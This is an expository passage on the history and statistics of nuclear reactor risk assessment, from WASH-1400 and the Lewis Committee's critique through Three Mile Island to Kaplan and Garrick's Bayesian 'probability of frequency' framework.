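The core melt figure surprised even Rasmussen. In May 1973, before his team had done much fault-tree work, he had given the commissioners a rough probability of 10^-6 for a core melt with serious health effects, and they had let the study go ahead partly because of that estimate. The draft of August 1974 put core melt at 6 × 10^-5, or 1 in 17,000. The figures differ partly because the earlier one covered only melts with serious health effects. In the final report, an accident that kills ten or more people soon afterwards has a probability of 1 in 3,000,000 per reactor-year, so only about one core melt in 150 would be that deadly. But many experts had assumed that any meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, and according to Wellock the study ended that assumption. It also shifted attention from reactor vessel rupture and the largest pipe breaks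 to small breaks, human error and common-cause failures.

Errors in the data affect that second finding less. If every failure rate were three times too low, the total would be badly wrong, but the ranking of the sequences might change little.

### Calculated rates beside counted ones

Few readers would open the technical appendices. The executive summary put its main result in graphs that plot the yearly frequency of accidents against the number of deaths, with one curve for 100 nuclear plants and others for air crashes, fires, explosions, dam failures and chlorine releases. It concludes that non-nuclear events are about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. A table gives the same comparison in words:

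| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Hurricane | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 25 years |
| Meteorite impact | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

The figure of one air crash in two years can come from counting crashes, but the reactor figures come from borrowed failure rates, estimates of human error, a model of how radioactivity spreads, and a list of accident sequences that may be incomplete. Both are plotted on an axis marked "frequency", so a reader would naturally take both as reports of how often something happens.

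The text also encourages that reading. Rasmussen's team defined risk as the frequency of an event times its consequences, and explained that an event with a probability of 10^-4 per year would occur on average once in 10,000 years. To show how the probability of an event that has never been observed can be known, the team gave the examples of 50 heads in a row and four of a kind in two successive poker hands. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC, presented the poker comparison to Congress in 1974. But the composition of a pack of cards is known, and a fair shuffle makes the two hands independent. The team had to estimate the corresponding facts about valves and operators, and it found independence the hardest to establish.

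The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that some of the non-nuclear entries were also calculations, and the figure for a crash that kills 1,000 people once in 2,000 years could hardly have come from records. The notes on uncertainty are harder to defend. They give the calculated reactor probabilities a factor of five either way, a 25-fold range. For the largest recorded events of other kinds, they allow a factor of five upward and twenty downward, a 100-fold range. The wider range has a reason, since a single extreme event is a poor basis for a rate, but it makes the calculated reactor probabilities look more certain than the rates for the worst recorded events.

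The Reactor Safety Study's best defence of its estimates was that, for probabilities this small, even a tenfold or larger error often does not matter. In its table, 100 reactors are 50,000 times less likely than aircraft to cause 100 early deaths, and they would still be 500 times less likely if the reactor estimate were a hundred times too low. This argument supports the comparison with aircraft as long as the study left out no important accident sequences. It does not help a regulator apply a failure target, because an error of a factor of two can determine whether a plant estimated at 5 × 10^-5 per reactor-year meets a limit of 10^-4.

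### The criticism up to 1977

About 90 organisations and individuals sent some 1,800 pages of comments on the 1974 draft. They included the EPA and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, which wrote jointly with the Sierra Club. The EPA praised the method but thought the comparisons were inaccurate because they set calculated risks beside risks estimated from experience and left later cancer deaths out of the totals.

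Rasmussen's team replied in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) that the curves were meant to give readers perspective and that it had made no judgment on whether the risk was acceptable. It agreed to show uncertainties on the comparison graphs. It defended treating cancers separately, arguing that nobody had comparable data for other causes such as air pollution. It did not explain why calculated risks belonged on the same graph as risks based on recorded events.

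The EPA also questioned several failure probabilities, including those in the control-rod calculation that the Lewis Committee later took up. In response, the team corrected its estimate of how often operators would fail to start a backup system that stops the reactor by injecting a neutron-absorbing liquid. It called the original figure of 3 in 100 an error and raised it to 1 in 10, which tripled the probability of the affected accident sequences. The team conceded that its figures for human error generally involved more subjective judgment than its others.

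The final report also added a calculation for large electrical fires like the one at the Browns Ferry plant, which the draft had discussed only qualitatively, and corrected minor errors elsewhere. After all the changes, the core melt figure fell from 6 × 10^-5 to 5 × 10^-5. The small difference is mildly reassuring about the arithmetic, but it doesn't test the assumptions that the draft and the final report shared.

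An American Physical Society study group, chaired by Harold Lewis of the University of California at Santa Barbara, made a more basic criticism in its April 1975 report, which was summarized that July in the *Physics Today* article *Nuclear reactor safety*. The group found no reason for substantial short-term concern about reactors. It thought that event trees and fault trees could help compare accident sequences, but wrote that "we do not now have confidence in the calculated absolute values of the probabilities". The group based this judgment on experience with very small probabilities because it lacked the resources to check the calculations independently.

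The group did make its own estimates of consequences, and for the same releases of radioactivity it calculated substantially more long-term harm than the draft had, especially from cancers and contaminated land. In the final report the team raised its average number of later cancer deaths about sevenfold, mainly because it had used a wrong value for how quickly weather removes radioactive caesium from the ground. The draft's error band for consequences, a factor of three, could not allow for the caesium error because the team did not yet know about it.

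The dispute over presentation continued after the final report. In March 1977 Representative Morris Udall held hearings on the report and told the NRC of a "widespread belief" that the study had given a misleading impression of the certainty and completeness of its conclusions. He asked for an independent group to write a new summary, but the NRC instead arranged a technical review of the whole study, led by Lewis.

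## What the Lewis Committee accepted and rejected, 1977 to 1979

The NRC set up its review of the Reactor Safety Study in the summer of 1977. Saul Levine, who had helped lead the study and now directed the NRC's research, asked Lewis to chair it. The two men drew up a list of members that included critics of the study, people who had praised it, and people who had taken no position. Three of the seven members, Lewis, Robert Budnitz and Frank von Hippel, came from the American Physical Society group that in 1975 had expressed no confidence in the study's absolute probabilities. A fourth, Walter Loewenstein, worked for the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the American electric utilities.

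Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but found much wrong with how Rasmussen's team had applied it. They saw no fundamental flaw in event trees and fault trees, which they regarded as plain logic. They could not tell whether the core melt figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was too high or too low. But they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, in general "greatly", though they could not say by how much. They thought the team's error range, a factor of five either way, was too small.

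The committee had found errors in both directions and could not tell which were larger. The calculated risk was too high because the study gave operators little credit for improvising during an accident and because regulators' cautious assumptions had influenced its choice of uncertain parameters. Omitted accident sequences and a weak treatment of common-cause failures made it too low. If these large errors partly cancel, the central figure may be about right even though the stated margin of error is much too narrow.

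A wider margin still matters to a regulator who compares means with a target, because it raises the mean even if the median stays the same. Raising the error factor on the study's median from 5 to 20 would raise the mean from about 8 × 10^-5 to 2.6 × 10^-4. Some critics had complained that the study reported medians, and readers had mistaken them for means. The committee thought this "should not have been a major issue", because anyone who knows the distribution can calculate one from the other. But that calculation requires an accurate spread, and the committee had just found that the study's reported spread was wrong.

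### Three control rods

The committee's main example of bad statistics came from the boiling-water reactor, which stops its chain reaction by inserting control rods. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three particular neighbouring rods would all fail. Experience gave about 10^-4 for a single rod. For the three together, the team used two models:

- In the lower model the rods fail independently, so the probability is 10^-4 × 10^-4 × 10^-4, or 10^-12.
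- In the upper model, one time in a hundred that a rod fails, all three fail, so the probability is 10^-2 × 10^-4, or 10^-6.

The team then took the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two figures, and got 10^-9. It called this procedure the square-root bounding model and used it to estimate common-cause failures.

Lewis and colleagues set out the reasoning behind the procedure in a general form. When nobody knows which model of a system is right, the probability of failure is

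P = sum over all models M of P(M) × Q(M)

Here P(M) is the probability of failure if model M is right, and Q(M) is the degree of belief that it is right. Exactly one of the models must be right, so the degrees of belief add up to one. The committee accepted this ("So far so good") and expected disagreement only about the choice of Q(M).

If the two models were the only possibilities, the formula would give these results for the three rods:

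| Belief in the upper model | Belief in the lower model | Probability that all three rods fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 99.9 percent | 10^-9 |
| 1 percent | 99 percent | 10^-8 |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 10^-7 |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 5 × 10^-7 |

The lower model contributes almost nothing in any row, so the answer is very nearly 10^-6 times the belief in the upper model. To arrive at 10^-9, an analyst must be 99.9 percent sure that the rods fail independently. That is hard to reconcile with the team's own view that common-cause failures were the most uncertain part of its work. Equal belief in the two models gives a plain average of 5 × 10^-7, which is 500 times the study's figure. (The committee rounded the average to about 10^-6.)

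Rasmussen's team assumed a continuous range of models rather than two weighted ones, with a log-normal distribution of belief over them and the upper and lower models equally far from the centre on a logarithmic scale. Under those assumptions the geometric mean is the median of the distribution, but the formula requires the mean. If the two models mark the 5th and 95th percentiles, the error factor is 1,000 and the mean is about 7 × 10^-6, which is higher than the upper model's value. The team's assumptions therefore don't yield 10^-9 as the average probability. The committee did not raise this point and called the geometric mean the average.

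The committee objected to how Q(M) had been derived. It considered the lower model's estimate absurdly low, since nobody believed that the rods were wholly independent. It also saw no reason to think that the two models were equally far from the truth, or that belief about them followed a log-normal curve. Choosing a different curve changed the answer by a factor of hundreds. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the committee wrote. Where data were so scarce, it preferred that analysts give an upper and a lower bound instead of a single figure, keep the bounds narrow enough to be useful, and carry them through the rest of the calculation.

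The NRC staff had since found better evidence in a test at the Kahl reactor in Germany, which showed that the shutdown system would not work because the plastic coating on its relays had not cured properly. The staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience, or 1.5 × 10^-3 per reactor-year. If operators test the system monthly, such a fault stays hidden for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of order when needed is about 6 × 10^-5, four to five times the study's estimate. One event is weak evidence, though engineers had found and corrected a similar fault at the Monticello plant in the United States before it started up. If the staff's figure is roughly right, the study's error for the shutdown system as a whole was far smaller than the 500-fold gap in the rod calculation.

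### Beliefs with a track record

The committee accepted that Q(M) was a belief. It considered the use of subjective probabilities "necessary and appropriate" and wrote that without them the study could not have drawn any quantitative conclusions about failure. It gave the example of horse racing, where the odds just before the start express the opinions of handicappers and, to some extent, the betting public, and where the results over many races agree with the odds remarkably well.

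Handicappers, however, learn the result within minutes, and there are enough races for anyone to compare the odds with the winners. Engineers can check their opinions about pumps in this way, but not their opinions about core melts. The committee pointed out that nobody on Rasmussen's team had given an opinion on the overall probability of core melt, only on individual steps, and that many of these opinions came from people who knew that kind of event. It gave rupture of the pressure vessel, the thick steel vessel that holds the core, as a doubtful case, because other industries had experience of pressure vessels but not under high pressure and intense radiation together. The committee wanted analysts to identify such cases clearly and to be extra cautious with any result that depended heavily on them.

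The committee accepted degrees of belief as inputs, but it trusted them because of a record of frequencies. It called probabilities "objective" only if they were measured in repeated trials. It considered estimates synthesised in other ways justifiable if the analysts made their judgments visible and estimated the uncertainty.

The committee was more critical of treating events with a known cause as random. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many safety systems at once. Seven of the eleven relief valves, which control the reactor's pressure, failed early. The other four failed after five and a half hours, because the operators had used them so often that the compressed air in their shared tank ran out. An earlier failure of these four would have been more dangerous, so the study team estimated its probability. It assumed that the valves were equally likely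 to fail at any moment, with an average time to failure of five and a half hours, and got 63 percent.

The committee remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next. A probability distribution describes chance variation only if something in the process varies by chance. The committee found few elements of chance in the fire, and it declined to say whether the study's estimate of a 1 in 300 chance of a core melt, given the fire, was better or worse than other people's estimates.

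### Accident sequences missing from the list

Experience can correct a failure rate, but it is a poor guide to what an analyst has left out. Lewis and colleagues considered it "conceptually impossible" for event trees and fault trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. They asked instead for a demonstration, with reasonable assurance, that the omitted sequences did not contribute significantly to risk. They counted a contribution as significant if it at least doubled the overall risk.

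There was some evidence that the study met this standard. Analysts had recalculated several sequences since its publication, but nobody had found a new one that doubled or tripled the total. Several hundred reactor-years of operation might also have produced the early stages of any important missing sequences, but nobody had recognised any, with the possible exception of the Browns Ferry fire. Some members concluded that missing sequences would raise the figure by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

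Von Hippel questioned in two footnotes whether anyone could apply the method to a system as complex as a reactor and become highly confident that core melt was much rarer than "the limit set by experience". The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record made rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year unlikely, but the further factor of 200 down to 1 in 20,000 depended on calculation. The committee as a whole could not say how wide the calculation's margin of error was.

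The committee accepted the argument that inventing new accidents to account for common-cause failures was pointless, because a common cause can melt the core only by way of some event tree. But it pointed out that the study had kept only the trees that looked reasonably probable under normal analysis, and that a fire or an earthquake could make a discarded tree important. The committee also did not accept the conclusion that earthquakes added little to the risk. The team had used the square-root method to estimate how often an earthquake would make two safety systems fail together, and had not counted how many pairs of systems could do so. The committee thought the main protection against common-cause failures was to guard against the events that start them, such as fires, floods and earthquakes, because engineers can list most of these.

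Design defects may not appear in failure data either. The committee compared two aircraft designs that component failure rates would not have distinguished. On a DC-10, a baggage door failed and buckled the structure between the cargo hold and the cabin, where the hydraulic lines ran. A Boeing 747 hit the runway lights at San Francisco and lost two of its three hydraulic systems, but its designers had kept the third far enough from the others to survive, and the aircraft landed safely.

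### Absolute and relative figures

The committee advised the NRC not to use the study's absolute figures uncritically in regulation or public policy. It said the agency should generally calculate absolute probabilities for a subsystem only where it had adequate data and could quantify the uncertainties. Where data were lacking, analysts could still work out bounds and trace accident sequences, "without pressure to quantify" the rest. But the committee wanted the NRC to make much more use of the method's relative results when deciding what to research, inspect and regulate. It complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect the study's findings about small pipe breaks, human error and transients (disturbances such as a loss of feedwater).

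An error that affects every sequence equally can leave their ranking unchanged, but the errors the committee found were often confined to particular sequences. Transients were the dominant source of risk in the study's boiling-water reactor, and the committee said that this conclusion depended heavily on the estimated probability that the reactor would fail to shut down. An unsound choice of Q(M) can therefore distort the ranking as well as the total.

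A ranking for one plant may also be wrong for another. The boiling-water reactor in the study had an automatic trip for its recirculation pumps, which cut the calculated probability of core melt after a failed shutdown tenfold. Many reactors lacked this feature in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978. The study did not estimate how much uncertainty such differences added when it extended its results to other reactors.

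The committee also questioned one of the study's main pieces of evidence for fault trees. Rasmussen's team had published a chart of 50 cases in which the observed failure rate was within a factor of four of the predicted rate. The committee noted that the successful predictions were for simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate is the known rate of a single component. These predictions were a weak test of whether fault trees work for complex systems.

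In its criticism of the report's presentation, the committee was harshest on the executive summary, which it thought should not have been portrayed as a summary. It blamed the summary's misuse in public debate on how it treated uncertainty and the full consequences of accidents. The committee also judged the peer review inadequate. Even expert readers had struggled to follow a calculation through the report, and part of the NRC staff had responded to criticism with what the committee called, at worst, a "siege mentality".

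### The industry's replies

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) had published its own reviews of the study. EPRI's *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* found that its reviews and the committee's generally agreed, except on failures to shut down and on whether the study's figures were too high. The committee had left the second question open. EPRI concluded that any underestimate was by a factor of less than four. Its most likely result was that the study's mean was 12 times too high and its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

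Two papers in *Nuclear Technology* continued the argument in 1981. Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981) examined the estimates of early deaths in *WASH-1400*. They replaced the study's uncertainty factor of 5 on probabilities with 20, and its factor of 4 on consequences with 15. They also thought the medians might be too high, by a factor of 12 for probabilities and 5 for consequences. If both changes are right, the upper bound for probabilities falls from 5 times the study's median to 20/12, or about 1.7 times, even though the uncertainty is much wider.

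The 1981 paper *WASH-1400* argues that the study perhaps understated its error bounds, but not necessarily "greatly". It compares the study's predictions with the operating experience of American commercial reactors, of similar reactors worldwide, and of both groups combined with US Navy reactors. It concludes that the study's median could be too low by at most a factor of four, and that its uncertainty could grow by at most the same factor.

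These replies support the committee on uncertainty more than they contradict it, because a factor of 13, or even an error factor of 20 in place of 5, is a large understatement of the uncertainty. The argument from experience does not fully support its conclusion about whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. Four times the study's median is 2 × 10^-4 per reactor-year, and ruling out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 15,000 reactor-years without a core melt. In 1978 the committee counted about 300 commercial reactor-years and some 2,000 naval ones, whose relevance it thought questionable. A few more years of operation could not close that gap, so a limit as tight as a factor of four must also rest on other assumptions.

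### The NRC's statement and Three Mile Island

On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded to the committee with a policy statement. The Commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's executive summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and promised corrective action. Hendrie (1979), the Commission's chairman, sent the statement to Congress the same day. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Chilk (1979), the Commission's secretary, told the staff to send the statement and the committee's report to every known recipient of the study at home and abroad.

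Many people took the statement to be a rejection of the whole study. Five days later, in "Nuclear Reactors", an episode of the television programme *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, Robert MacNeil introduced it as the withdrawal of the NRC's endorsement of the 1975 report. Henry Kendall, a physicist and a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that the industry's claim to have proved reactors safe had "essentially been demolished". He added that reactors might not be unsafe, but nobody could rule it out. John Taylor of the reactor builder Westinghouse replied that the NRC had not withdrawn its endorsement and meant to use the techniques more effectively. Representative Udall recalled that supporters had used the study to help pass a law limiting the industry's liability for accidents.

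Lewis took neither side. He did not think the review showed nuclear power to be less safe than people had believed, but he said "we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were". His statement was about how much people knew, but Kendall and Taylor both wanted to use it to draw conclusions about the reactors themselves.

In the following weeks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told one correspondent that it had accepted the committee's report but had not withdrawn its support for the study. On 2 February the Illinois Commission on Atomic Energy (1979) wrote to Hendrie about the NRC's press release. In reply to a letter of the same date, the NRC said that the press release and the committee's report were consistent if read carefully. In *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Hendrie (1979) told a House subcommittee on 26 February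 that the safety record of licensed commercial plants, then about 440 reactor-years, supported the NRC's approach to regulation.

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although engineers learned this only years later. The accident combined a transient, a small leak and human error, the contributors to risk that the committee had accused the NRC of neglecting. The committee had been less prescient about the operators, because it thought the study had quite likely underrated their ability to control an accident, although it also warned that they might make matters much worse.

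If the partial melt counts as a core melt, one had occurred in roughly 440 reactor-years. The chance of at least one by then was about 2 percent at the study's median rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and 10 percent at the top of its stated range, 1 in 4,000. An uncertainty factor of 20 would raise the top of the range to 1 in 1,000 and the chance to 36 percent. A single accident cannot establish the rate, but this one is easier to reconcile with the wider margin the committee had called for.

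## Kaplan and Garrick's distribution over an unknown frequency, from 1981

The Lewis Committee thought the Reactor Safety Study had understated its uncertainty, but it did not set out a general form for reporting uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick, two consultants who worked on reactor risks, proposed one in 1981, in the first issue of the journal of the new Society for Risk Analysis. The society had appointed a committee to define "risk". Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the committee gave up after four years and suggested that each author define the word in his own way.

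### Risk as a list of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick use a case from Los Angeles to show that risk depends on what the observer knows. Some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said he ran no risk by reaching in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

In their definition, an analysis of risk answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario, its likelihood and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. The following list uses invented figures:

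| Scenario | Probability per year | Damage | Probability per year of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 10^-2 | $1 million | 1.101 × 10^-2 |
| Large leak | 10^-3 | $10 million | 1.01 × 10^-3 |
| Core damage | 10^-5 | $1 billion | 10^-5 |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom of the list. Plotted against damage, it gives a risk curve, like the curves of deaths in the Reactor Safety Study.

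Kaplan and Garrick prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, because a single number cannot show how scenarios differ. Under the common definition, probability times consequence, all three scenarios have the same risk, an expected loss of $10,000 a year, although one is a repair bill and another could bankrupt the owner.

### The lottery basket

Frequentists and subjectivists had argued for two centuries about what probability means. Kaplan and Garrick thought both were right but were using the same word for different ideas, so they reserved "probability" for a state of knowledge.

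To give a probability a definite meaning, Kaplan and Garrick asked the reader to imagine a blindfolded person drawing one coupon from a thoroughly mixed basket of 1,000, numbered 1 to 1,000. They call the reader's confidence that the number will be 632 or less "probability 0.632". A racegoer who gives a horse a probability of 0.632 is as confident that the horse will win as that the coupon's number will be 632 or less. Aven, in *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, uses a similar standard, an urn of balls. He prefers it to defining a probability by the bets a person would accept, since bets also depend on the person's attitude to money.

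The basket works only if people can compare any two uncertain statements and decide which is more likely, which Kaplan and Garrick take as an axiom. The axiom is easier to accept for a horse and a coupon than for the study's core melt figure of 5 × 10^-5, which corresponds to one winning coupon in 20,000. Few people could tell whether one in 20,000 or one in 200,000 better matched their confidence. The comparison is easier for opinions about single steps, where the numbers are larger.

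### Belief spread over a frequency

People who see a risk curve often ask how confident the analyst is in it, which seems to make no sense if the curve already expresses confidence. Kaplan and Garrick begin their answer with a coin. The probability of heads on the next toss is a single number. But if someone asks what percentage of 10,000 tosses will be heads, nobody knows in advance, so the answer is a distribution of belief over the possible percentages.

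They treat accidents in the same way. Let f be the frequency with which a scenario would occur if people repeated the same course of action many times, and let p(f) be the analyst's distribution of belief over f. This is the "probability of frequency" form of result. The probability of the event on a single trial follows from it as the average of f, weighted by belief:

P = ∫ f p(f) df

Suppose an analyst thinks that a plant's core damage frequency has one of three values:

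| Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Belief | Frequency × belief |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 40 percent | 0.04 × 10^-4 |
| 10^-4 | 50 percent | 0.50 × 10^-4 |
| 10^-3 | 10 percent | 1.00 × 10^-4 |
| Average | | 1.54 × 10^-4 |

The analyst's probability of core damage in the next year of operation is 1.54 × 10^-4. About two thirds of it comes from the highest rate, which the analyst considers 10 percent likely. The formula has the same form as the Lewis Committee's sum over models, with possible rates in place of possible models.

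The average rate is enough to calculate the chance of an accident in one reactor-year, but not the chance of a given number of accidents across a fleet. Suppose that 100 plants share the same unknown rate and run for 100 years each. An analyst who kept only the average would expect 1.54 accidents and would calculate a 21 percent chance of none and a 0.02 percent chance of eight or more. With the full distribution, those chances are 55 percent and 8 percent. Both are higher because the plants share the same unknown rate.

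Kaplan and Garrick's "level 2" definition of risk gives each scenario a distribution over its frequency instead of a single likelihood, and the damage may have a distribution too. The result is a family of risk curves, each marked with a level of confidence. The analyst is 90 percent confident that damage of a given severity or worse happens no more often than the 90 percent curve shows.

Kaplan and Garrick thought that a distribution over the unknown frequency made the notion of relative risk unnecessary. Analysts had compared designs because they did not trust the figures for each design alone, and Kaplan and Garrick proposed putting the two families of curves side by side. This can mislead when the designs share an uncertainty. If two plants use the same poorly understood valve and one has an additional backup, that plant is safer whatever the valve's true failure rate, but its curves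 may overlap the other plant's almost completely. To compare the designs, the analyst has to calculate the difference between them for each possible failure rate of the valve.

### Learning from a plant's own record

Kaplan and Garrick explain updating with the frequency of turbine trips, or unexpected shutdowns, at one plant. An analyst has general engineering knowledge, the experience of similar plants, and the plant's own record of k trips in T years. The first two go into the prior, the belief held before the analyst looks at the plant's record. Bayes' theorem then gives the belief after looking, called the posterior:

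p(f | record) = p(f) × p(record | f) ÷ p(record)

The likelihood, p(record | f), is the probability of seeing the record if the true frequency were f. If trips occur independently and at a constant rate, the likelihood of k trips in T years is (fT)^k e^(-fT) ÷ k!. Dividing by p(record), which is the same for every f, makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that experience at similar plants suggests one, two or four trips a year, and that this plant has had nine trips in three years:

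| Trips per year | Belief before | Chance of nine trips in three years | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 percent | 0.3 percent | 1 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent | 6.9 percent | 60 percent |
| 4 | 25 percent | 8.7 percent | 38 percent |

Three years of records reduce the probability of the lowest rate to nearly zero. For core damage, the same procedure changes the distribution very little. If the plant in the earlier example runs for 40 years without an accident, the average frequency falls only from 1.54 × 10^-4 to 1.51 × 10^-4.

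Kaplan and Garrick also described a newer, two-stage procedure. The analyst starts with only engineering knowledge, then uses the records of similar plants to estimate how much the frequency varies from plant to plant. That estimate, the population variability curve, becomes the prior for the plant in question. The curve describes how actual rates vary among plants, so it is a frequency distribution. It expresses a degree of belief only when the analyst applies it to one plant without knowing where that plant falls in the population.

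### Scenarios that nobody has thought of

Kaplan and Garrick conceded to critics of the Reactor Safety Study that no list of accidents can be complete. They denied that this was an argument against building reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. All the analyses would be incomplete, but not necessarily to the same degree. Coal-fired stations had far longer accident records than reactors, and a long record includes accidents that nobody predicted.

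Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category to the list for all "other" scenarios. They wrote that Bayes' theorem "applies exactly as before", so the analyst can use it to assign the category a frequency. The evidence is that no such scenario has occurred, since an analyst would have listed it if it had.

A calculation shows how much this evidence is worth. A gamma distribution is a convenient prior for an unknown rate, with a density proportional to f^(a-1) e^(-bf) and a mean of a/b. After k events in T years it remains a gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone who wants to assume as little as possible, has a = 1/2 and b = 0. If 300 reactor-years have passed without a core melt from an unlisted scenario, the mean of the result is

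0.5 ÷ 300 = 1.7 × 10^-3 per reactor-year

This mean is more than 30 times the Reactor Safety Study's median for all listed scenarios and about 19 times the study's mean. The ratio of the two medians is about 15. If an analyst added this mean to the study's, accidents that nobody had described would account for about 95 percent of the mean core melt frequency.

Other priors give very different answers from the same record:

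| Prior for the "other" category | Mean before | Mean after 300 reactor-years without an event |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely (a = 1, b = 0) | Not defined | 3.3 × 10^-3 |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0) | Not defined | 1.7 × 10^-3 |
| Expects one in 1,000 (a = 0.5, b = 500) | 10^-3 | 6.3 × 10^-4 |
| Expects one in 100,000 (a = 0.5, b = 50,000) | 10^-5 | 9.9 × 10^-6 |

An analyst who begins with no confidence in the list ends with an alarming figure, more than 300 times that of an analyst who trusted the list from the start and still does. The record is too short to show which figure is right. Kaplan later used a similar example of his own, in which a hundred mice all stay healthy after a dose. He noted that this rules out a high rate of illness but can't show which of the low rates is the true one.

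Kaplan and Garrick's evidence is also flawed because they move a scenario to the main list as soon as it happens, so the count for the "other" category is zero whatever the true rate. Suppose there are 1,000 unlisted ways to melt a core, each with a frequency of 10^-5 per reactor-year, for a total of 10^-2. In 300 reactor-years about three of them will happen, and analysts will add those three to the list. The other 997 still add up to almost 10^-2, about six times the 1.7 × 10^-3 that the Jeffreys prior gives. It is sounder to count the accidents that were missing from the list when they happened. With the same prior, three in 300 reactor-years would give a mean of 1.2 × 10^-2, close to the true figure.

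The category did make critics and defenders put a number on their disagreement. By 1997 Kaplan had made completeness part of the definition of risk, defining it as the "complete" set of triplets, meaning all the possible scenarios or at least the important ones. This definition gives analysts a goal but doesn't help show that anyone has reached it.

### An early trial on core melt

Apostolakis and Mosleh had already applied a distribution over an unknown frequency to core melt in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence* (1979), which combined operating experience with expert opinion. Apostolakis, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, had set out the subjectivist view of probability in *Nuclear Safety* in 1978. Kaplan and Garrick cited that 1978 article and thanked him for his encouragement.

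American reactors had run for 310 reactor-years without a core melt. Apostolakis and Mosleh counted the Browns Ferry fire as 0.03 of a melt and expressed this record as a gamma prior with a = 0.12 and b = 120. They then treated the Reactor Safety Study's estimate and its critics' views as new evidence. They judged that the study's most likely value, 1.5 × 10^-5, was probably ten times too low. Their resulting distribution had a mean of 1.7 × 10^-4 per reactor-year, but its most likely value was 1.8 × 10^-5, almost the same as the study's. Rasmussen cited the analysis to a House subcommittee in February 1979.

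Easterling (1980), in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, asked how so little experience could cancel the tenfold correction made in the analysis under review. That analysis gave expert opinion as much weight as a record of one core melt in 6,667 reactor-years. Adding 0.03 melts in 310 reactor-years should have changed almost nothing, yet the most likely value fell to about an eighth of what it had been.

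Easterling traced this to the form of the prior. A record of k events in T years gives a likelihood proportional to f^k e^(-fT), and the gamma density contains the factor f^(a-1). A prior with a = 0.12 therefore works like a record of minus 0.88 core melts in 120 reactor-years, which cancelled most of the one melt in the expert opinion. The prior had been considered cautious because its mean was 10^-3 per reactor-year. But half of its probability was on rates below 1.6 × 10^-5 per reactor-year, and 5 percent was on rates below one in 13 trillion reactor-years.

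A negative count is not a mistake in itself, since by the same reckoning the Jeffreys prior is a record of minus half an event. The trouble was its size beside a likelihood worth a single event. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1980), in their *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method"*, agreed that the prior gave more weight to very small frequencies than their knowledge justified. They compared their result with the one that Easterling preferred:

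| Core melts per reactor-year | Most likely value | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apostolakis and Mosleh | 1.8 × 10^-5 | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 1.7 × 10^-4 | 5.0 × 10^-4 |
| Easterling and Martz | 1.4 × 10^-4 | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 2.9 × 10^-4 | 6.8 × 10^-4 |

The most likely values differ eightfold, while the means differ by a factor of 1.7. Anyone who summarised the analysis by its most likely value would have seen support for the Reactor Safety Study, but the mean was about twice the study's rate.

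Martz (1979), in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method*, had a different complaint: he thought Apostolakis and Mosleh had the method backwards, because operating data belonged in the likelihood and opinion in the prior. The order alone makes no difference to the answer, since Bayes' theorem multiplies the two. Martz's recalculation contained an algebraic error, which Apostolakis and Mosleh pointed out and he later corrected. Both sides could find each other's mistakes because each had written down its distributions, and Apostolakis and Mosleh considered this the main merit of their method.

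### The imagined millions of years

Kaplan and Garrick defined a plant's frequency by imagining that the plant runs for millions of years. Martz (1993), in *Is Probability of Frequency Too Narrow?*, reports that two critics, Clarotti and Howard, considered the frequencies of rare events in PRA to be fictional parameters, which nobody should interpret as the result of repeated trials.

The objection is partly right. No plant runs for a million years, and a core melt ends the run. To imagine repeating the trial, the analyst has to decide what stays the same. If everything stays the same, down to a crack in a particular pipe, the accident may happen every time or never, and the frequency is one or zero. If only the drawings stay the same, the frequency is an average over good and bad construction. The imagined experiment has no definite result until the analyst makes this choice, and two analysts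 may choose differently without either being wrong.

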